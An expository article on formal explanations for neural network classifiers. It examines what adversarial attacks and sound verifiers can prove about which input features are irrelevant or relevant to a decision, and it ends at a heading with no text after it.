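# Can explanations by irrelevant features be certified, or only tested by attack?

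## Irrelevant features, attacks and proofs: the question

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might identify a handwritten digit as one of the ten digits, or sort a loan application into "approve" or "decline". Many classifiers are neural networks, which learn their behaviour from examples and have far too many numerical parameters for anyone to read off the reasons for a decision. Explainable AI is the field that tries to supply those reasons. One branch of it, formal explainability, identifies part of the input and proves that the decision stays the same as long as that part keeps its values, whatever happens to the rest. The rest is then irrelevant to the decision, and irrelevance in this sense can be proved or refuted.

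Proofs of this kind take a lot of computation. We can learn which features matter with less computation by attacking the classifier, which means searching for a change to the input that flips its decision. Attacks and proofs give different kinds of evidence, so they support different conclusions about a feature.

### Scores, features and budgets

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, returns one score per class, called a logit, and chooses the class with the highest logit. *Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability* (Durand, 2025) gives an example with three classes and the logits 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5. The network chooses the first class, with margins of 0.5 and 1.5 over the other two. The decision changes once either margin drops below zero, so checking whether the decision can change means checking whether the smallest margin can drop below zero.

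A feature is one input variable of the classifier. For images, it is usually one pixel with all its colour channels, so a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 features, although the network takes 3,072 numbers as input. Images in MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, are greyscale and measure 28 by 28 pixels, so each has 784 features.

Small changes to these features can have large effects. In a well-known case from a 2015 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, which Durand reproduces, a faint pattern laid over a photograph of a panda leads a network to classify it, with high confidence, as a gibbon. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. They define a small change by setting a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest amount by which each feature may change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.05 lets each value rise or fall by up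 to 0.05, and all the pixels can change at once. Researchers also use other measures of size, such as the sum of all the changes, but Durand uses the limit per feature.

A classifier is locally robust at an input if no change within the budget alters its decision. The property covers only that input and its immediate surroundings, and gives no information about other images.

### When a set of features is irrelevant

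Local robustness lets every feature change. Formal explanations come from letting only some of them change. Take an input x, a budget ε and a set I of features. The set I is irrelevant if the following holds:

for all x′: if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i in I, and x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every feature i outside I, then the classifier makes the same decision on x′ as on x.

Fixing the features outside the irrelevant set I at their values guarantees the classifier's decision. These features form a sufficient set, which is the explanation. If no feature can be removed from this set without breaking the guarantee, the set is minimal and is known as an abductive explanation. The decision to be explained is the one the classifier actually made, whether or not it was correct. Durand remarks that even a misclassified image calls for an explanation.

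The definition applies to sets of features, so checking each feature separately is not enough. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) uses a model that reads two integers and answers 2 if both are zero or less, and 1 otherwise. On the input (3, 2) it answers 1. Changing either number alone leaves the answer at 1, because the other is still positive. Each number is therefore irrelevant by itself, but the two together are not, since setting both to zero changes the answer to 2. The input therefore has two minimal explanations, both correct.

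An explanation can be correct but too trivial to be useful. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) point out in *VERIX* that if the classifier is locally robust at x, every feature is irrelevant and the explanation is empty. Only a larger perturbation budget could then produce a non-empty one. If the classifier is so sensitive that no feature can be freed, the explanation is the entire input, which is also trivial. A useful explanation requires a classifier that is stable in some features and sensitive in others.

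Most explanations used in practice are instead feature attributions, which score each feature's importance. SHAP, one of the most popular methods, approximates the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. A saliency map typically marks each pixel by how much a tiny change in it would alter the output. These scores are quick to compute, but a low score doesn't guarantee that the classifier's output will stay the same when that feature changes. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, mentions an explanation that fitted a declined loan application and an approved one equally well. The two approaches can also include different features in an explanation. For a handwritten 2, a person would point to the white stroke. The sufficient set that Wu and colleagues compute also includes dark background pixels, because whitening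 some of them might turn the figure into a 0 or a 3.

### One example against infinitely many inputs

"Some allowed change flips the decision" and "no allowed change flips the decision" are exact opposites, but they differ greatly in what it takes to establish them. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, write the first as a "there exists" formula and the second as a "for all" formula. Their running example, which is small enough to work through by hand, is a classifier with three features that can each be any real number. It outputs 1 if x₁ is strictly between 0 and 2 and 4x₁ is at least x₂ + x₃, and 0 otherwise. On the input (1, 1, 1), it outputs 1.

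If each feature can move by up to 1, a change in the first feature alone can flip the decision, because the classifier outputs 0 when x₁ is set to 0 and the other features stay the same. This single input proves that the decision can flip, and anyone can check it by running the classifier once.

Now ask whether the second and third features are irrelevant. Trying out values will never settle this, because there are infinitely many pairs to try. A short argument does it. With x₁ held at 1, the left side of the inequality is 4, while x₂ and x₃ can each rise to 2 at most, so their sum never exceeds 4. The decision holds for every allowed pair, and the first feature alone is a sufficient set. (Huang and Marques-Silva cap the sum of the changes at 1 instead of each change separately. The conclusion is the same.)

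If the budget rises slightly, to 1.01, the argument fails. Each feature can now reach 2.01, so their sum can reach 4.02, and the decision flips in one corner of the allowed square. That corner takes up about one part in 20,000 of the square's area. Someone who tested a thousand random pairs would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing no flip, and might well conclude that the two features do not matter.

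Real attacks search more cleverly than that. The standard method, projected gradient descent, starts at a random point within the budget. It computes the direction to move each feature that most weakens the current decision, takes a small step that way, pulls back any feature that has exceeded the budget, and repeats. Running it from several starting points improves the odds of success. On the toy classifier, a search guided by the difference between 4x₁ and x₂ + x₃ would go directly to the bad corner. Deep networks are harder to search. Durand notes that finding the worst perturbation in one is generally intractable, and a search may stop at a harmless point while a harmful one lies elsewhere. So a successful attack produces a counterexample that holds regardless of whether we trust the method that found it, but a failed attack doesn't show that no counterexample exists.

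A verifier is a program that attempts the proof. It receives the network, the input, the budget and the set of features free to change, and it returns one of three answers:

- proved: no allowed perturbation flips the decision;
- refuted: some allowed perturbation does, usually with the offending input attached;
- undecided: the program found neither a proof nor a counterexample.

The third answer arises because many verifiers compute a lower bound, a number that the smallest margin cannot fall below, rather than the smallest margin itself. Suppose the smallest margin over all allowed changes is 0.1. An attack might find no input with a margin below 0.3, and a fast verifier might prove only that the margin is at least −0.2. The decision is safe, but neither result proves it. A more careful calculation that raised the verifier's bound to 0.05 would complete the proof. Attacks thus bound the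 smallest margin from above and verifiers bound it from below, and a case is undecided when zero lies between the two bounds.

The gap can be wide even for trivial sums. Durand gives the example of subtracting a variable x, which lies between 0 and 1, from itself. The result is always 0, but plain interval arithmetic puts it anywhere between −1 and 1, because it tracks only the range of each quantity and not the fact that both are the same x. Errors of this kind accumulate from layer to layer in a network.

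A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it always ends with either a proof or a counterexample. Soundness is essential here because a single false proof would classify a feature that matters as irrelevant. Completeness can require a lot of computing time. Marques-Silva observes that the exact solvers behind much of this research do solve their problems, given enough time. But deciding local robustness is NP-hard for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values through and turn negative ones into zero. In the worst case, the running time of every known exact method grows extremely fast with the size of the network. A sound but incomplete verifier leaves some questions undecided in exchange for speed, but its proofs are as reliable as those of a complete one.

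### From free values to a budget

The definition of an irrelevant set is older than its use on large networks. It comes from logic, where a prime implicant of a formula is a minimal set of variable settings that makes the formula true whatever values the other variables take. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) applied this idea to classifiers that compute probabilities. In its example, a classifier decides on university admission from four yes-or-no features: work experience, first application, entrance exam passed and good grades. The classifier rejects a first-time applicant who has work experience but failed the exam and has poor grades. The exam and grades suffice for that decision, whatever the values of the other two features. The classifier admits an applicant with all four features, and that decision has three minimal explanations: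 work experience and grades; work experience, first application and exam; and first application, exam and grades.

With four yes-or-no features there are only 16 possible applicants, so a complete table can serve as the proof. Shih and colleagues also compared their explanations with anchors, an earlier kind of explanation that fixes part of an input so that the decision is highly likely to stay the same. With Shih and colleagues' explanations, the decision stays the same with probability 1.

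Ignatiev and colleagues brought the idea to neural networks, under the name "abductive explanations". They translated the network into a system of constraints and used a solver to look for values of the freed features that lead to another class. If none exist, those features are irrelevant. The networks were very small, with one hidden layer of at most 20 neurons. For networks that tell two MNIST digits apart, one explanation took about 53 seconds on average and kept 64 per cent of the 784 pixels, which leaves about 280 proved irrelevant.

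Both groups let a freed feature take any value it could have. A black pixel may turn white while every other freed pixel changes too. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) still uses this version, defining abductive explanations for neural networks with every freed feature ranging over its whole interval. This requirement is so strict that in the three-feature example above, without any budget, no feature is irrelevant and the explanation is the entire input. Wu and colleagues think unlimited changes may be too coarse to be useful, and Durand adds that it is very hard to prove a decision stable across the whole input space.

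The remedy was to bring in the budget. According to Wu and colleagues, La Malfa and others did this in 2021 for models that process text, where a change means moving a word's numerical representation within a small region or swapping the word for one of its nearest neighbours. Huang and Marques-Silva then gave a general treatment that includes the older definition as a special case. If distance is the number of features changed and the budget equals the total number of features, the budget rules out no changes. Wu and colleagues applied the bounded version to images.

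Once a budget is fixed, a set of features is irrelevant exactly when the classifier is locally robust to changes in that set alone. Any tool that tests or proves robustness can therefore, with small adjustments, work on explanations too. However, a certificate applies only within its budget. As the toy classifier shows, a certificate for ε = 1 guarantees nothing at ε = 1.01.

### Durand's two notions

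Exact verification does not extend to the networks and budgets typical of robustness research. Durand's doctoral thesis, defended at the Université Paris-Saclay in December 2025, therefore distinguishes two properties a model can have on a given input. A model is ε-formally explainable if VeriX, Wu and colleagues' procedure for testing features one after another with an exact verifier, returns an irrelevant set that is neither empty nor the whole input. It is *empirically* ε-formally explainable if the same procedure with an incomplete verifier certifies at least one feature, but not all, as irrelevant, and an attack allowed to change every feature flips the decision.

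In the second notion, each feature declared irrelevant is still proved irrelevant, but the evidence that any relevant features remain comes from an attack. Durand's distinction leaves open which networks allow the full proof and how much an explanation is worth on networks where only the weaker test is feasible.

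## Logic: what a successful attack proves about changed and unchanged features

Comparing the altered input from a successful attack with the original shows which features the attack changed and which it left alone. This does not prove that all the changed features matter or that the unchanged ones are irrelevant. Basic set logic shows what the comparison does prove, and how a proof of irrelevance can make the same attack more informative.

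### Sets that can flip the decision

For a given input and perturbation budget, a set of features is contrastive if some allowed change to its members flips the decision while all other features keep their values. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) equivalently defines a set as contrastive exactly when its complement is not sufficient. Every set of features is therefore either contrastive or irrelevant, but not both.

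A contrastive set stays contrastive when features are added, because the added features can keep their original values. A sufficient set also stays sufficient when it grows, and an irrelevant set stays irrelevant when it shrinks. A contrastive explanation is a minimal contrastive set, meaning that removing any feature would make it irrelevant. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) give the example of a loan. A minimal sufficient set answers "Why did I get the loan?", and a minimal contrastive set answers "Why didn't I get the loan?"

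Their main theorem connects the answers through hitting sets. A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them. Every minimal sufficient set is a minimal hitting set for the contrastive sets, and every minimal contrastive set is a minimal hitting set for the sufficient sets. The result builds on Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems, and Huang and Marques-Silva showed that it also holds within a budget.

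To prove the theorem, suppose a set X shares no feature with some contrastive set. Fixing X leaves that whole contrastive set free to change, so the decision can flip and X is not sufficient. Conversely, if X is not sufficient, the features outside X form a contrastive set that shares no feature with X. So the sufficient sets are exactly the sets that share at least one feature with every contrastive set. Exchanging the roles of sufficient and contrastive sets gives the other half.

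Shih and colleagues' example of a university applicant with all four favourable features illustrates the theorem. No single feature appears in all three explanations of the decision to admit, so changing one feature cannot get the applicant rejected. Changing any two features can, unless the two are first application and exam. Neither of those appears in the explanation that consists of work experience and grades, so changing both does not affect the decision.

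A feature is logically relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and logically irrelevant otherwise. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, point out that minimal contrastive sets give the same list of relevant features. If a feature i is in a minimal sufficient set X, then removing i makes X insufficient, so the remaining features include none from some minimal contrastive set. The full set X does share a feature with that contrastive set, and that feature must be i. So i also belongs to a minimal contrastive set, and the same argument works in the other direction.

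### What the changed features prove

Let S be the set of features that a successful attack changed. The altered input is itself the evidence that S is contrastive. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove the same for attacks that limit how many features change instead of how far each one moves. Four things follow:

- Not all features are irrelevant, so the explanation cannot be empty.
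- No irrelevant set contains the whole of S. If a verifier certifies one that does, the verifier is unsound.
- Every sufficient set includes at least one feature from S.
- At least one feature in S is logically relevant.

The last point holds because S contains a minimal contrastive set. That set has at least one member, since changing nothing cannot flip the decision, and all its members are logically relevant.

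The attack identifies a relevant feature in only two cases. In the first, S has only one member, which is relevant and belongs to every explanation. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, call such a feature necessary and show that a feature is in every explanation exactly when changing it alone can flip the decision. In the second case, S is minimal, and all its members are relevant.

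But an attack cannot prove that S is minimal, meaning that no smaller set can flip the decision. One can shorten S with little computation by restoring the changed features to their original values one at a time, running the classifier after each step, and keeping every reversal that preserves the flip. The result may not be minimal. Huang and Marques-Silva describe a classifier with two features between 0 and 1, which answers 1 on the input (1, 1). The answer changes to 0 at (0.5, 0.5), (0, 1) and (1, 0), but not if only one feature falls to 0.5. With a budget of 1, an attack might return (0.5, 0.5). Restoring either feature then undoes the flip, so both seem necessary, although lowering either one alone to 0 would have flipped the decision. To reach a minimal set, Huang and Marques-Silva use a complete verifier at each step to check whether any allowed values of the remaining features can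 still flip the decision.

The same classifier shows how explanations change with the budget. At a budget of 0.5, the decision flips only if both features change, so fixing either one is enough to preserve the decision, and each feature is an explanation by itself. At a budget of 1, changing either feature alone can flip the decision, so the only explanation contains both.

A successful attack remains successful under any larger budget, so contrastive sets can only accumulate as the budget grows. But a feature that is logically relevant at one budget can become irrelevant at a larger one. Suppose the second feature could no longer flip the decision alone, even at a value of 0. At a budget of 0.5, both features would still be relevant, because the flip at (0.5, 0.5) needs both. At a budget of 1, the first feature could flip the decision alone, so the second would drop out of every explanation.

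### Features the attack left alone

Three small examples show how little an attack reveals about the features it did not change. Each uses a classifier with two binary features, and the attack budget allows both to change.

| Classifier and input | Minimal contrastive sets | Minimal sufficient sets | Logically irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND at (1, 1) | {1} and {2} | {1, 2} | none |
| OR at (1, 0) | {1} | {1} | feature 2 |
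| OR at (1, 1) | {1, 2} | {1} and {2} | none |

A feature that a successful attack leaves unchanged can still be necessary for the decision. For example, AND outputs 1 on the input (1, 1). An attack switches feature 1 to 0, which changes the output to 0, and stops without changing feature 2. But the only explanation includes feature 2, because the output stays at 1 only if both features do.

Marques-Silva uses a very small neural network that computes OR as an example, with input (1, 0). Its single ReLU unit computes max(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, 0), and the answer is 1 whenever the result is positive. Switching feature 1 to 0 again flips the answer. This time the unchanged feature 2 is irrelevant to the original decision and is in no explanation, because while feature 1 stays at 1, the answer is 1 whatever the value of feature 2. But the flip depends on feature 2 staying at 0, since switching both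 features would give (0, 1), where the answer is still 1.

OR at (1, 1) is like the earlier classifier that reads two integers. A verifier would correctly certify each feature alone as an irrelevant set, but the two together are not an irrelevant set. Both features are still logically relevant, because each is an explanation on its own.

"Irrelevant" therefore has two senses. A feature in a certified irrelevant set can change freely along with the rest of the set, as long as everything outside the set stays fixed. A logically irrelevant feature can change freely alongside *any* irrelevant set, which is a much stronger property. The features outside an irrelevant set I contain a minimal sufficient set, and a logically irrelevant feature is not in that set, so it can join I without weakening the guarantee. In OR at (1, 1), feature 1 is irrelevant in the first sense but not the second, since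 it cannot join the irrelevant set {2}.

Most algorithms for formal explanations certify irrelevance only in the weaker sense, and their results depend on the order in which they test the features. The standard procedure starts with all features fixed and frees them one at a time. If a verifier proves that the decision still cannot flip, the feature stays free; otherwise the procedure fixes it again. On OR at (1, 1), the procedure frees whichever feature it tests first and leaves the other as the explanation. With an exact verifier, every feature that remains fixed at the end is logically relevant, because the final set is minimal. The freed features might also be relevant, since another order could have kept some of them.

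Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, remove the need for a testing order by shrinking the allowed region step by step and discarding irrelevant features as they go. The resulting explanation is minimal only relative to their approximate bounds, so they use attacks to estimate how far it is from a truly minimal one. Even without a testing order, a decision can still have several explanations. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) describes formal feature attribution, which avoids choosing among them by weighing each feature according to its role in all of them. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that one pass through the complete list of explanations is enough to decide which features are relevant. But the list can grow exponentially with the number of features.

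### Unchanged features that support a flip

Features like the second one in OR at (1, 0) have also led to a dispute about Shapley values, the importance scores that SHAP approximates. Marques-Silva and Huang give an example with four yes-or-no features. The classifier outputs 1 if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1, and 0 otherwise. On the input (0, 0, 0, 0) it outputs 0. The only explanation is {2, 3, 4}, so feature 1 is logically irrelevant. Yet feature 1 has the largest Shapley value in absolute terms, 0.17 compared with 0.12 for each of the others.

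Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that Shapley values are misleading. They write that feature 1 plays no role in setting the answer to 0 or in changing it. The first claim is right, but the second is true only in the sense that feature 1 belongs to no minimal contrastive set. Switching feature 2, 3 or 4 flips the answer while feature 1 stays at 0, but setting feature 1 to 1 blocks every flip. Feature 1's score of 0.17 is therefore a poor guide to what guarantees the decision, though it reflects a real effect on the answer. Such cases are fairly rare. Among the 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features, 1.9 per cent have an input on which a logically irrelevant feature gets the highest score. It is much more common for some logically irrelevant feature to get a score other than zero, which happens in 99.7 per cent of the functions.

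Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, work out which unchanged features are enough to keep a decision flipped. They begin with a minimal contrastive set and an altered input that changes exactly its members. Then they explain the altered input by finding a minimal set of its features that guarantees the new decision. This set always includes all the changed features. If it left one out, that feature could return to its original value without undoing the flip, so a smaller set would have been contrastive from the start. The other members of the set are unchanged features that have to keep their original values, and together they form the support of the flip. Features outside the set can take any value without undoing the flip.

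Their example is a classifier that answers 1 if features 1 and 2 are both 1, or if feature 3 is 1. On the input (1, 0, 0) it answers 0, and the only explanation is {2, 3}, so feature 1 is logically irrelevant to that decision. Switching feature 2 to 1 flips the answer as long as feature 1 stays at 1, whatever the value of feature 3, so this flip depends on feature 1. Switching feature 3 to 1 flips the answer whatever the values of the other features, so that flip needs no support. In larger models the same flip can have several different supports, and the order of testing again determines which one the procedure finds.

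The experiments computed one such explanation for each of 3,755 decisions on 21 tabular datasets with 7 to 60 features. They covered tree ensembles, which add up the scores of many small decision trees, and ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons. The procedure always finished, taking on average about 2 seconds for the trees and 0.3 seconds for the networks. The network experiments also tested an improved altered input, which changes the same features but moves the input further into the new class.

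| | Tree ensembles | ReLU networks | ReLU networks, improved input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed features, mean | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Supporting features, mean | 8.2 | 20.6 | 19.3 |
| Share of features left free, mean | 58.3% | 17.4% | 22.2% |
| Cases with no free feature | 0.2% | 21.8% | 11.8% |

Changing one or two features was usually enough to flip a decision, but on the networks, guaranteeing the flip typically required holding many features fixed. In about a fifth of the cases, every unchanged feature had to be held fixed, so the guarantee covered only the altered input itself. So many features had to be fixed partly because the solver stopped right at the edge of the new class for 35 per cent of the altered inputs. A small change in other features can undo the flip there, which is why the improved inputs helped.

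The figure for tree ensembles is misleadingly high because many of the free features are ones the trees never use. Of the features the trees do use, 48.9 per cent were free. On a dataset called promoters, the model uses only one of 58 features, and the other 57 make up the 98.3 per cent that count as free.

Under these guarantees, each free feature can take any value in its range. A perturbation budget would make the guarantees easier to obtain, so the networks' low share of free features does not carry over directly to images with small budgets. The low share still shows that the features a successful attack leaves unchanged can contribute a great deal to its result.

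### Changed features that do nothing

A successful attack can change a feature that has no influence on the classifier's decisions. Huang, Cooper and colleagues use a classifier with four yes-or-no features that answers 1 if at least two of the first three are 1, and never uses the fourth. On the input (1, 1, 1, 1), an attack that switches all four features to 0 succeeds, although changing the fourth contributes nothing.

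Typical attacks on images change nearly every pixel. Projected gradient descent starts from a random point, so it has usually changed most pixels before its first step, and its steps are not designed to restore them. If it succeeds on a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, this proves that at least one of roughly a thousand features is logically relevant, which is hardly more than showing that the classifier is not robust at this input.

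Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva measured how many changes are unnecessary in a related setting. They compared their results with methods that search for a counterfactual, a nearby input with a different decision, without proving anything about other inputs. One of these methods, by Wachter and colleagues, keeps the total size of the changes small but not the number of features changed. On a dataset of sonar readings with 60 features, it changed 59 on average for both tree ensembles and networks. The minimal contrastive sets for the same decisions had about four features for the tree ensembles and two for the networks.

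For each altered input that Wachter's method had found across all 21 datasets, Ignatiev and colleagues then computed a minimal set of features that guarantees the new decision. For the tree ensembles, this set left out at least one changed feature in 99.2 per cent of cases, and in those cases it left out half of them on average. The decision would still have flipped if all the omitted features had kept their original values. For the networks, the set left out at least one changed feature in 82.6 per cent of cases, with an average of 18.7 per cent of the changed features omitted. Unneeded changes were less common with DiCE, a method that favours few changes, but still occurred in 22.6 per cent of cases for the tree ensembles and 9.2 per cent for the networks.

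### Adding a proof to the attack

An attack on many features rarely identifies a relevant one by itself, but it can when combined with a certificate. Suppose a verifier has certified a set I of features as irrelevant, and i is a feature outside I. If an attack that may change only i and the features in I succeeds, then i is logically relevant.

Huang and colleagues prove this in terms of sufficient sets:

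1. Because I is irrelevant, the features outside I form a sufficient set. Call it R.
2. The attack flipped the decision while every feature of R except i kept its value. So R without i is not sufficient.
3. Now shrink R to a minimal sufficient set by dropping features for as long as the guarantee holds.
4. Feature i must remain. If it did not, R without i would contain a sufficient set and would therefore be sufficient itself, which contradicts step 2.

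So i belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and to every one that lies within R. This holds no matter how many features of I the attack changed or how slightly it changed i.

In OR at (1, 1), the attack that switches both features shows only that at least one of them is relevant. Together with a certificate that {1} is irrelevant, it proves that feature 2 is relevant. Likewise, the attack and a certificate that {2} is irrelevant prove that feature 1 is relevant.

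The argument extends to attacks on all features at once, like the one in Durand's empirical notion. The changed features include a minimal contrastive set that cannot lie entirely within I, so at least one changed feature outside I is logically relevant. If the attack changed 300 features outside I, we cannot determine from the proof which of them are relevant. Restricting the attack to I and one other feature removes the ambiguity but requires a separate attack for each feature outside I.

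The argument needs only a sound certificate for I and an altered input that flips the decision when the classifier is run on it. A fast, incomplete verifier and an ordinary attack can therefore provide everything required. The argument also covers features that an incomplete verifier labels "counterfactual", provided that such a flip exists. A feature that stays fixed only because the verifier ran out of time has no such flip as evidence. Huang and Marques-Silva treat a timeout as a counterexample, which keeps the set of fixed features sufficient but may leave in it features that a more powerful verifier would have freed.

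If a feature is logically relevant, some explanation contains it, and the argument works when the irrelevant set I is the complement of that explanation. One well-chosen certificate and one successful attack are therefore always enough to prove relevance. Proving that a feature is logically irrelevant requires ruling out such a flip for every irrelevant set, so deciding relevance generally takes more computation than finding a single explanation.

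## Attack-based tests: what success and failure show

A certificate and a successful attack can together prove that a particular feature is relevant. Durand uses the same two tools to address the broader question of whether a model has any non-trivial explanation on a given input.

### Why the empirical notion exists

VeriX-incomplete, Durand's version of the VeriX procedure, replaces the exact verifier with a faster one that may return no answer. It therefore sorts features into three sets: I for those proved irrelevant, R for those proved to let the prediction flip when released, and U for those left undecided.

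In practice, R stays empty. A feature can enter R only if changing just that feature and members of I flips the predicted class. Durand reports that attacks do not find such flips, because the verifier has already proved that all but one of the features they may change are jointly irrelevant. Bounds alone cannot refute irrelevance either, because the verifier would have to show that every allowed perturbation changes the class, and leaving the input unchanged is an allowed perturbation.

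Suppose the verifier certifies 200 of an image's 1,024 pixels as irrelevant and leaves 824 undecided. The 824 form a sufficient set, but they might be irrelevant too. In that case the classifier is locally robust, the true explanation is empty, and the verifier left the 824 pixels undecided only because its bounds are loose. Durand's definition rules out this case by adding an attack.

Take a classifier f, an input x with d features and predicted class y, a budget ε, and an attack A that returns an altered input x′ within the budget. Then f is empirically ε-formally explainable for x and A if two conditions hold:

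- VeriX-incomplete returns an irrelevant set I with 0 < |I| < d;
- f assigns x′ to a class other than y.

The attack may change every feature. The definition refers to a particular attack because another attack might give another answer.

### A positive result is a proof

Despite the word "empirically", an input that passes this test has a proved non-trivial explanation. Exact VeriX would also return a set that is neither empty nor everything, whatever the testing order:

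1. The altered input x′ is within the budget and flips the decision, so the set of all features is not irrelevant. An exact verifier therefore never certifies it.
2. VeriX-incomplete certified at least one feature, i. Every subset of an irrelevant set is irrelevant, so {i} is irrelevant.
3. Exact VeriX returns a set that cannot be enlarged, because adding any other feature would allow a flip. The empty set can be enlarged by adding i, so it is not the set that exact VeriX returns.

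This is the definition of ε-formally explainable. The proof requires a sound verifier and an altered input that anyone can check by measuring its distance from x and running the classifier. It does not require running the exact verifier, which matters because Marabou, the one VeriX uses, cannot load the network that Durand studies.

We cannot tell from the proof which features exact VeriX would free. Even with the same testing order, the incomplete procedure can free a different and larger set, contrary to Durand's claim that its set is always contained in the exact one and so is never larger. Consider a classifier with three binary features that answers 1 if feature 1 is 1, or if features 2 and 3 are both 1. On the input (1, 1, 1), exact VeriX frees feature 1 first and then has to fix the other two. An incomplete verifier might fail to prove that feature 1 can be freed. The procedure would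 then keep it fixed and could free features 2 and 3. The resulting set {2, 3} is larger than the exact set {1} and shares no feature with it. The proof above still works, because step 3 uses only the fact that the exact set cannot be enlarged.

An input that fails the test may still have a non-trivial explanation. It fails if the verifier certifies no feature or if the attack finds no flip, and a better tool might succeed in either case. The share of inputs that pass is therefore a lower bound on the share with non-trivial explanations.

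A weak attack here makes a network look less explainable than it is, whereas in robustness research it makes a network look more robust than it is. Each pass rate is still a valid lower bound, but comparing two networks can mislead if the attack works less well on one of them.

### Pass rates on an ordinary network

Durand ran the test on a seven-layer convolutional network trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes. The verifier was CROWN, a fast, incomplete method that bounds the logits with linear functions of the input. The experiment used 300 test images, each with 1,024 features.

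| Budget | Images that pass | Features certified irrelevant, mean over all 300 images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25/255 | 40 (13%) | 747 (73%) |
| 0.5/255 | 82 (27%) | 418 (41%) |
| 1/255 | 174 (58%) | 210 (21%) |

These budgets are tiny. Ordinary image files store brightness in 256 levels, so 1/255 is a single step and the smallest budget is a quarter of a step. Lowering the budget makes irrelevance easier to prove but flips harder to find, and the pass rate falls.

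At the smallest budget, 260 images fail. For 33 of them, CROWN proves that no allowed perturbation changes the decision, so the explanation is empty. The other 227 are undecided. The number of images with a non-trivial explanation could therefore be from 40 to 267.

The average of 747 certified features includes the images that fail. Without the 33 images proved to have empty explanations, the average drops to about 713. Even this lower average doesn't show that a typical explanation contains the remaining 300 or so pixels, since most of these images may have no relevant pixels at all.

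At larger budgets, the attack succeeds more often and the verifier becomes the limiting factor. With a budget of 8/255, 293 of the 300 images pass, but the verifier certifies only seven features on average. On TinyImageNet, whose images have 4,096 features, 887 of 1,000 images pass at the same budget, with an average of six certified features. For some images, the verifier cannot certify any. Passing requires only one certified feature, so an image can pass with 1,023 of its 1,024 pixels in the explanation. The pass rate therefore means little without the size of the certified set. Durand concludes that a network needs some robustness before its explanations become useful, which motivates the special training methods discussed later.

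### Why a strong attack can still fail

These experiments used AutoAttack, which runs four attacks and succeeds if any of them does. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced it because the results of projected gradient descent depend heavily on settings the user chooses.

Two of the four are versions of projected gradient descent that set their own step size. They start with a step size of twice the budget and check progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps helped, or the best result has stopped improving, they halve the step size and continue from the best point so far. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches another class. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. It uses only the network's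 outputs, so it still works when gradients are uninformative.

The two gradient-based versions differ in their loss, the quantity they try to increase. The standard choice is cross-entropy, which grows as the probability of the current class falls. An attack that uses it can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. For example, the logits 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5 from the first section give the first class a probability of about 0.55. Multiplying all logits by 1,000 changes no decision on any input, but it brings the probability of the first class so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to 1. The computed gradient is then zero, so the attack has no direction to follow.

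Croce and Hein's alternative divides the gap between the two highest logits by the gap between the highest and the third highest. In the example, this ratio is 0.5/1.5, or one third, both before and after the multiplication. The loss is the negative of this ratio, so increasing the loss brings the two leading classes closer together. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets nine alternative classes in turn.

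This failure also occurred in a published model, a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and projected gradient descent achieved little. Dividing the logits by a constant, which again changes no decision, made the same attack much more effective.

Gradient masking occurs when a network lacks useful gradients, so attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes three ways defences cause it. Some make the gradient point in unhelpful directions, some add randomness to the network or its input, and some chain so many computations together that the gradient explodes or vanishes. Such defences withstand ordinary attacks but not attacks adapted to them.

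Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test over 50 classifiers from 35 papers that had proposed robust models. They measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and on which the attack fails. Their values were lower than the originally reported ones in all but two cases, and by more than 10 per cent for 13 models. The original evaluations had also relied on failed attacks as evidence of robustness, and some of those papers had tried to follow published guidelines.

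The choice of loss alone changed the measured robustness. Across 43 models, average robust accuracy under a well-tuned version of projected gradient descent was 54.8 per cent with cross-entropy and 50.4 per cent with a loss based on the difference between logits. The self-adjusting version with Croce and Hein's loss lowered it to 48.5 per cent.

Checking for signs of masking does not solve the problem. Researchers had begun to trust defences that showed none of five common signs. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) present a defence that passes this test although masking is still the main source of its apparent robustness. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

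Durand's ordinary network was not designed to resist attacks, and AutoAttack can handle badly scaled logits, so many of the 227 undecided images may well be robust at a quarter of a brightness step. But the failed attacks do not prove that any particular image is robust.

### Using attacks in place of a verifier

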